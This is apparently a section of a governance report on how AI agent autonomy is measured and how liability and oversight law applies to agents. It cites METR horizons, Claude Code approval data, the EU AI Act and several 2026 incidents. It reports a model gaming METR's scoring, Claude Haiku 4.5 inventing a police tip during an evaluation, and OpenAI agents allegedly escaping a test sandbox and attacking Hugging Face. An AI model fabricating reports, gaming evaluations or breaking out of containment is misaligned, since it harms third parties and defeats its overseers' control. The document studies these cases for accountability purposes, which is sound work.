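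*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, likewise lists autonomy alongside goal complexity and the ability to work with other agents. It also quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which says an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. A program that follows a fixed script overnight without supervision has almost no autonomy by that definition, but is near the top of the scale by Feng and colleagues' definition.

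A rule based only on autonomy can easily regulate the wrong agents. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million actions by agents for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule that used only the autonomy score would be stricter about the reminders. These scores are a model's estimates, but the difference between the two tasks is plausible.

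Summing the dimensions into one score brings back the weighting problem of the ALFUS scores. A legislator can avoid this by setting separate conditions instead of a total. For example, a duty might apply whenever an agent can take an irreversible action without human approval.

### Capability, permission and use

Even people who agree to measure only autonomy measure different things. Some test what a model can do without help, some look at what its settings allow it to do, and others look at what it does when people use it.

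The best-known measure of unaided ability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

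*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

where *a* and *b* are numbers that fit the model's record. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *a* equals *b* log *t*, since *p* is then one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. The name misleads many people into assuming the latter. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using this kind of task length to measure goal complexity, which seems a better description than autonomy.

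The horizon has also become hard to measure. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, under an agreement that let OpenAI review and approve the published post. The result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model appeared to have gamed the scoring. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and its task suite at the time was unreliable above 16 hours. A law covering models with a horizon above 24 hours would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under the second and third methods but not under the first, which is METR's standard.

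In November METR updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

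Equal steps on the scale are not equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

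METR also warns that its test tasks are cleaner than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the comparison mixes different kinds of task.

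Claude Code shows how much the three measures can differ. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models it could run on around January 2026, had a horizon of nearly five hours.

| Measure | Claude Code around January 2026 | What a rule could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do unaided | Succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours | Tests and safeguards before release |
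| What the settings permit | By default, the user approves each action | Duties about defaults, warnings and access |
| What it does in use | Works for about 45 seconds in a typical turn | Monitoring after release, and accident inquiries |

The five hours are a person's working time and the 45 seconds are the agent's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, Anthropic concludes that people gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. The opposite is also possible. A simple program that watches an inbox all night has little capability but uses all of the considerable permission it has been given.

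Capability is the right measure of autonomy for rules about releasing a model, because a user or a thief can change the settings afterwards. It is a poor guide to who should be held responsible for an accident. If an agent deletes a shop's orders, investigators need to know what the agent was allowed to do, who allowed it and what it did. Settings suit rules about product design because an inspector can read them and the developer chooses the defaults. Data on use can show whether people behave as the designers expected, though the company that runs the service may be the only one that has them.

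### Approving everything in advance

A user can turn a Level 4 agent into something close to Level 5 by approving all its actions before it starts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. Many users had also let the program run Python code without asking, and some may not have realised that this allows an agent to do almost anything.

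Feng and colleagues' definition depends on design, so the agent stays at Level 4 as long as its developers built it to ask for approval. In use, it differs from Level 5 only because the user can still interrupt and redirect it, which helps only if she is watching. A certificate should therefore reflect the most permissive setting the product offers. A developer who wanted a lower level would have to remove that setting.

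A programmer who gives an AI agent blanket approval to act has chosen only a category of actions, like an officer who sends a drone to attack any tank in a valley. If the agent deletes a shop's order records, the programmer can explain why she gave it access to them, but not why it deleted them.

Requiring a user to approve each of an agent's actions might not help much. Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so to test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

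Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had missed. Using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not risking their own work, so programmers at a real company may be more careful. These limitations do not as easily explain the fall in refusals over a session, which fits the earlier experiments on automation bias. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

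The five levels do not account for the checks that auto mode's classifier performs. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the original request, so these checks do not count as user involvement. Claude Code therefore became more autonomous on their scale when the default changed, even though Anthropic's tests suggest that it also became safer. A rule that treated a higher level as proof of greater danger would discourage this change.

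People pay attention to some requests for approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want something different, so this does not prove that they would notice a dangerous one. But it suggests that asking a person once about the overall approach is more useful than asking many times about individual commands.

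Experienced users also supervise agents differently. Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from being in the loop towards being on the loop. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, but counting interruptions does not measure whether people stop the agent when it is about to do damage.

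### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They argue mainly that the more control a user gives up, the greater the risks to people. They conclude that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

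Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of a Level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they think developers might be justified in building one for a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. Developers might also be justified if the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. Because people lose control of a fully autonomous agent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent is contained, reliably aligned with human aims and very limited in what it can do.

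The exception for closed environments is hardly a disagreement, since a sealed environment is itself a constraint set in advance. The exception for users who make things worse does challenge Mitchell and colleagues' claim that giving up control always adds risk. Anthropic's experiment partly supports this challenge. The testers' approval added almost nothing to the classifier's, and people who rely on their own approval alone may be less safe than people who leave approval to a program. But the classifier also constrains the agent, so the experiment is evidence that agents need constraints and that a person is not always the best one to apply them.

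The 1980 alarm can be read similarly. People prevented a disaster because they had independent evidence and time to compare it. A user who sees only a command and an "approve" button lacks both the evidence and the time.

The word "developed" is also a problem, because whether an agent meets Mitchell and colleagues' definition depends partly on its settings and access, which the user or the deployer often controls. A coding agent that skips all permission prompts comes close to the definition on an ordinary computer but not on a sealed test machine. A ban on building such agents would have to either cover ordinary coding tools or miss the people who remove the limits. A rule about what access a company may give an unsupervised agent would be easier to apply.

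### Agents that direct other agents

Suppose the programmer gives the double-charge problem to a coordinating agent. The coordinator assigns the payment code to one agent, the tests to another and the customer database to a third, and approves each of their steps. The database agent proposes to delete payment records it has flagged as duplicates. The coordinator approves, and 300 customers lose the records of genuine orders.

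Feng and colleagues define a user as either a person or another AI agent. The coordinator is therefore the database agent's user, and because it approved the deletion, the database agent was working at Level 4 or below. Its certificate could correctly put it at Level 4 even though no person knew about the deletion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has a similar problem because the direction that limits an agent's autonomy can come from another AI system.

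Counting agents as users makes sense for engineers who need to know which programs will work well together. Feng and colleagues point out that a group of Level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it. An accountability rule, however, needs to rate the whole system by what a person does. On that basis, the programmer was at most an approver of the final result, and she was not an observer during the deletion.

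Checks by other agents may catch mistakes, but they are not equivalent to independent human checks. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A coordinating agent could raise that chance by catching errors, but it will catch fewer if it runs on the same model as the agents it supervises and tends to misread the same records.

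The model's developer may be unable to reconstruct what an agent did. When other companies connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic sees individual actions but cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same job. It estimated that 73% of these actions had a person in the loop in some way, but it cannot see any later review in the customer's own systems. The deployer who assembled the agents is better placed to record which request led to each step and whether a person or a program approved it.

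A deployer could also require a person's approval for any irreversible action, however many agents stand between that person and the action. Anthropic's data suggest this would cause few interruptions, since only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the actions itself, and some actions are reversible only if somebody has prepared a way to undo them. An agent that assumed there was a backup would consider deleting the shop's orders harmless, so the deployer would have to check that one existed.

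## Liability and oversight rules for AI systems and agents

If an AI agent deletes an online shop's order records and nobody made a backup, someone has to bear the loss. The agent's degree of autonomy does not settle who, because a court needs a person or company that can pay. Legislators have still written autonomy into several AI laws. The EU includes it in its definition of AI, and California bars defendants from using it as a defense.

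### The definition in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. A system needs very little autonomy to meet this definition.

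The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in every input still qualifies if nobody specifies its exact output. Software that recommends a treatment from symptoms a doctor enters is therefore independent enough to qualify, even though the doctor makes every decision.

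By that reasoning, a pocket calculator would also be independent enough, since the user does not specify the answer. The requirement to infer excludes it, because recital 12 leaves out programs that only execute rules written by people. Learning during use is optional. The Commission also describes the capacity to infer as the key to a system's autonomy, so the autonomy condition excludes hardly anything by itself.

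Conventus Law's *Guidance On “AI systems”. Does An Elephantine Definition Matter?* calls the definition opaque and says the guidelines make it even less clear. This criticism is fair for older kinds of software. The guidelines include medical expert systems built from knowledge that specialists encoded but exclude programs based on rules defined only by people, so a firm whose software uses a long list of hand-written rules may not know whether it is covered. The guidelines cannot settle the question because they are not binding, as the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) noted.

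One advantage of the low threshold is that a company cannot take its software outside the Act by having an official approve each result, as it might under a law on decisions made "solely" by machines.

### When the Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The Act's list includes hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and some police work. The oversight requirements therefore apply to a program that only ranks job applicants for a recruiter, but not to a spam filter or even to an agent that rewrites a shop's payment code overnight, though the agent acts with more autonomy than the ranking program.

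Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For face recognition in public places and similar uses, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

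These duties cover the information, competence and authority to refuse that the benefits official with 72 seconds per claim would need, which is much of what an inspector would want to know about her. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to argue that "support" includes enough time. The Act also does not require anyone to measure how many errors she catches.

Safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. If hospital software only recommends a dose, a display that shows the underlying readings might be enough. If it also runs the pump, the nurse needs an alarm and a way to stop it.

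Tying the duty to the use is sensible because an inspector can find out what software is for more easily than how autonomous it is. This works less well for general-purpose agents. If the shop's owner asked the coding agent to shortlist applicants for a sales job, the agent would be doing high-risk work. Under the Act, a deployer who puts a system to a new, high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties, which a small shop is unlikely to know about or be able to perform.

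None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Laws that make autonomy irrelevant to liability

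California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" alleged by the plaintiff. The section defines AI in nearly the same words as the EU's AI Act, so it also covers software with very little autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted" and says that some AI developers had tried to use the defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support for the bill from unions and opposition from the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce.

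AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. The shop would still have to prove, for example, that the agent's developer had been careless. The California Civil Code also lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how far others were at fault. The California Legislature clarified these points in amendments in September 2025.

The foreseeability exception is large. A developer may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may argue that nobody could have known what it would do, which is a legal version of Matthias's argument about learning machines. To support this defense, the developer has to show what its tests revealed and what other companies knew, rather than just call the agent "autonomous".

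The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because victims do not have to prove carelessness. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This directly answers Matthias's argument, at least on compensation.

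Proving a defect in an AI model could be very hard for someone with no access to it. The directive therefore lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.

Manufacturers keep some defences, including one that applies if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict that defence. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they did not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they did not use for work at all. It would not cover the shop's lost business records or a rejected job application.

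A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with some of these cases by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement, leaving such claims to national law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for EU rules with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Recent incidents had raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. The Product Liability Directive is a poor fit for such harm because it does not hold manufacturers liable for products they never put on the market or into service.

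### Five legal models for an agent's acts

When an AI agent acts for someone, a court can compare the agent to several things already covered by law. The comparison affects who pays and what the victim has to prove.

| The law treats the agent as | Who pays | What the victim usually has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The person or company that used it | That the user was careless |
| An electronic agent in contract law | The party it acted for | That it made a contract, which the party then broke |
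| Something like an employee | The company that put it to work | That it did wrong in the course of its work |
| A product | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the damage |
| A legal person | The agent, from its own funds or insurance | The same as against any other defendant |

The tool model is the usual starting point. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result. The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the site stated the opposite, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

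Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because treating the chatbot as a separate entity would have left Moffatt with a claim against something that had no money.

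The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that people use to act without reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of it. If a shop's agent orders 5,000 gift boxes instead of 500, the shop normally has to pay for all 5,000.

Mistakes are harder to judge, because their effect in contract law often depends on what the other party knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld automatic currency trades made at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the trading software and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That approach works for a fixed program but would be much less helpful for an agent that later develops its own strategy.

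The employee model is better for victims, because an employer pays for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But the employee must have done something wrong, and a program cannot be negligent in the ordinary sense. To solve this problem, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI be held to objective standards, based on how a reasonable person would have acted, so that nobody has to find out what the software intended.

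Lawyers can combine these models. Someone defrauded by the shop's agent might claim against both the shop, as the agent's user, and the developer, as its manufacturer, and leave them to argue about how much each should pay.

### Whether an agent should be a legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they caused. Legal personality requires neither consciousness nor self-government, since companies have it, as do certain rivers in some countries. A robot with compulsory insurance could pay victims promptly, without a trial about which engineer was careless. Legal personality could also help the victims of agents with no traceable owner.

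More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields opposed the idea in a 2018 open letter to the Commission, arguing among other things that it overestimated what robots could do. That objection is much less convincing now. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a better one in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), warning that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability.

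The shield works in the same way as an underfunded company. Victims can collect no more from an agent than the assets it holds. An agent with $50,000 that causes a loss of $2 million can pay at most 2.5% of it, and if its owner owes nothing more, the owner has little reason to prevent losses above $50,000. The law could require more insurance, but it could place that requirement on the owner, as it does for cars, without making the agent a person.

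Legal personality would also give companies a reason to exaggerate their products' autonomy. A manufacturer that now tells regulators its product needs supervision would gain from calling it autonomous if that moved the debts to the machine. A register of owners, or duties for the companies whose computers run the agents, would be a less risky way to deal with ownerless agents. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

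### Singapore's framework and the SAFE AI Act

In January 2026 Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, one of the first government documents written specifically for agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. The framework asks them to assess the risks and limit an agent's access beforehand, make specific people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do and what they are responsible for.

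Autonomy is one factor in assessing an agent's risk, along with the agent's access to sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and organisations should check that this approval remains effective. A voluntary framework provides no compensation, but it can affect a lawsuit, because a company that ignored the framework would find it harder to persuade a judge that it had taken reasonable care.

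Some members of the US Congress want to put AI liability into federal law. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and leave stronger state laws in place.

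"Unintended" is more useful than "autonomous" here because it does not depend on how much a person supervised the agent, but it does not specify whose intention counts. If a thief tells an agent to empty somebody's bank account, the thief intended the result and the developer did not. A rule based only on the developer's intention would make the developer pay for the theft, while a rule that also considered the user's intention would leave the victim to seek compensation from the thief.

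### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. One of those pages was a police page asking the public for information. The model wrote that it might have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

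According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had been forbidden to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received “false homicide tip”*. This was 81 days after the tip was submitted, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

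Suppose the tip had instead reached a detective, who spent a week on it and questioned an innocent neighbour, and the neighbour lost his job as a result. Nobody would dispute which company was involved, because Anthropic had developed the model, deployed it and given it the task.

A person who had written the tip might have committed a crime, because Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about an incident while knowing that one has none. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, so nobody had the knowledge that the offence requires. This is the same gap that Sparrow found in the law of war, on a much smaller scale.

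If the model was a tool, the neighbour would have to prove that Anthropic was careless. American judges sometimes use a formula from a case of 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. Adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions would have cost almost nothing. Anthropic could answer that a ban on forms would have made the test less useful, which raises *B*, but it could also have tested the model on copies of websites. A great many web pages have forms, so it was not hard to foresee that a model performing tasks on random pages would eventually send one.

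Treating the model as an employee would suit the neighbour better. The model was doing the work Anthropic had given it and had broken none of its explicit instructions, so the tip clearly came in the course of that work. The court would still have to find that sending the tip was a wrong, but it could do so by the standard of a reasonable person, since no reasonable employee would invent a witness in a murder case.

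Product liability would probably not help the neighbour, because a lost job is neither an injury nor damage to property. Under the new European directive, however, he could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness. The rules on electronic agents are irrelevant because nobody made a contract. If Claude Haiku 4.5 were a legal person, he could sue it, but he would recover only the money someone had set aside for it.

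The police department could struggle to recover its costs under every model. American courts often refuse to let a city charge the person who made ordinary public services necessary, so taxpayers might still have to pay for the detective's week of work.

In reality, there was almost no harm to compensate, and accountability mattered more than liability. Anthropic described the cases of this kind as having "minimal real-world impact" in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and said it had notified each government agency involved. It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Still, the police depended on the company to discover and report the tip. Neither AB 316 nor the Product Liability Directive requires a developer to report such an incident, and a victim who never learns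 that an AI was involved cannot use either.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A more serious incident the same month led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the agents had escaped from what OpenAI had intended as an isolated test environment.

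The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous, and of ignoring or missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, obstructed the investigation and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

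Bonta's lawyers reject the idea of "rogue" AI and call the attack "entirely foreseeable", but they also write that the models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible. A zookeeper who leaves the lion's cage open cannot predict whom the lion will attack, but is still to blame because an attack of some kind was likely. If a court accepts this reasoning, a developer could not use a model's unpredictability to show that the harm was unforeseeable, and evidence of that unpredictability would be a reason to contain the model better.

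OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point could help either side. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may have been as careful as its competitors, but it could hardly claim that the problem was unexpected.

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state wants a court order against the practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which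 is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The order would matter more than the penalties for future tests, because it could require containment and monitoring before anyone is harmed, without a ruling on how autonomous the agents were.
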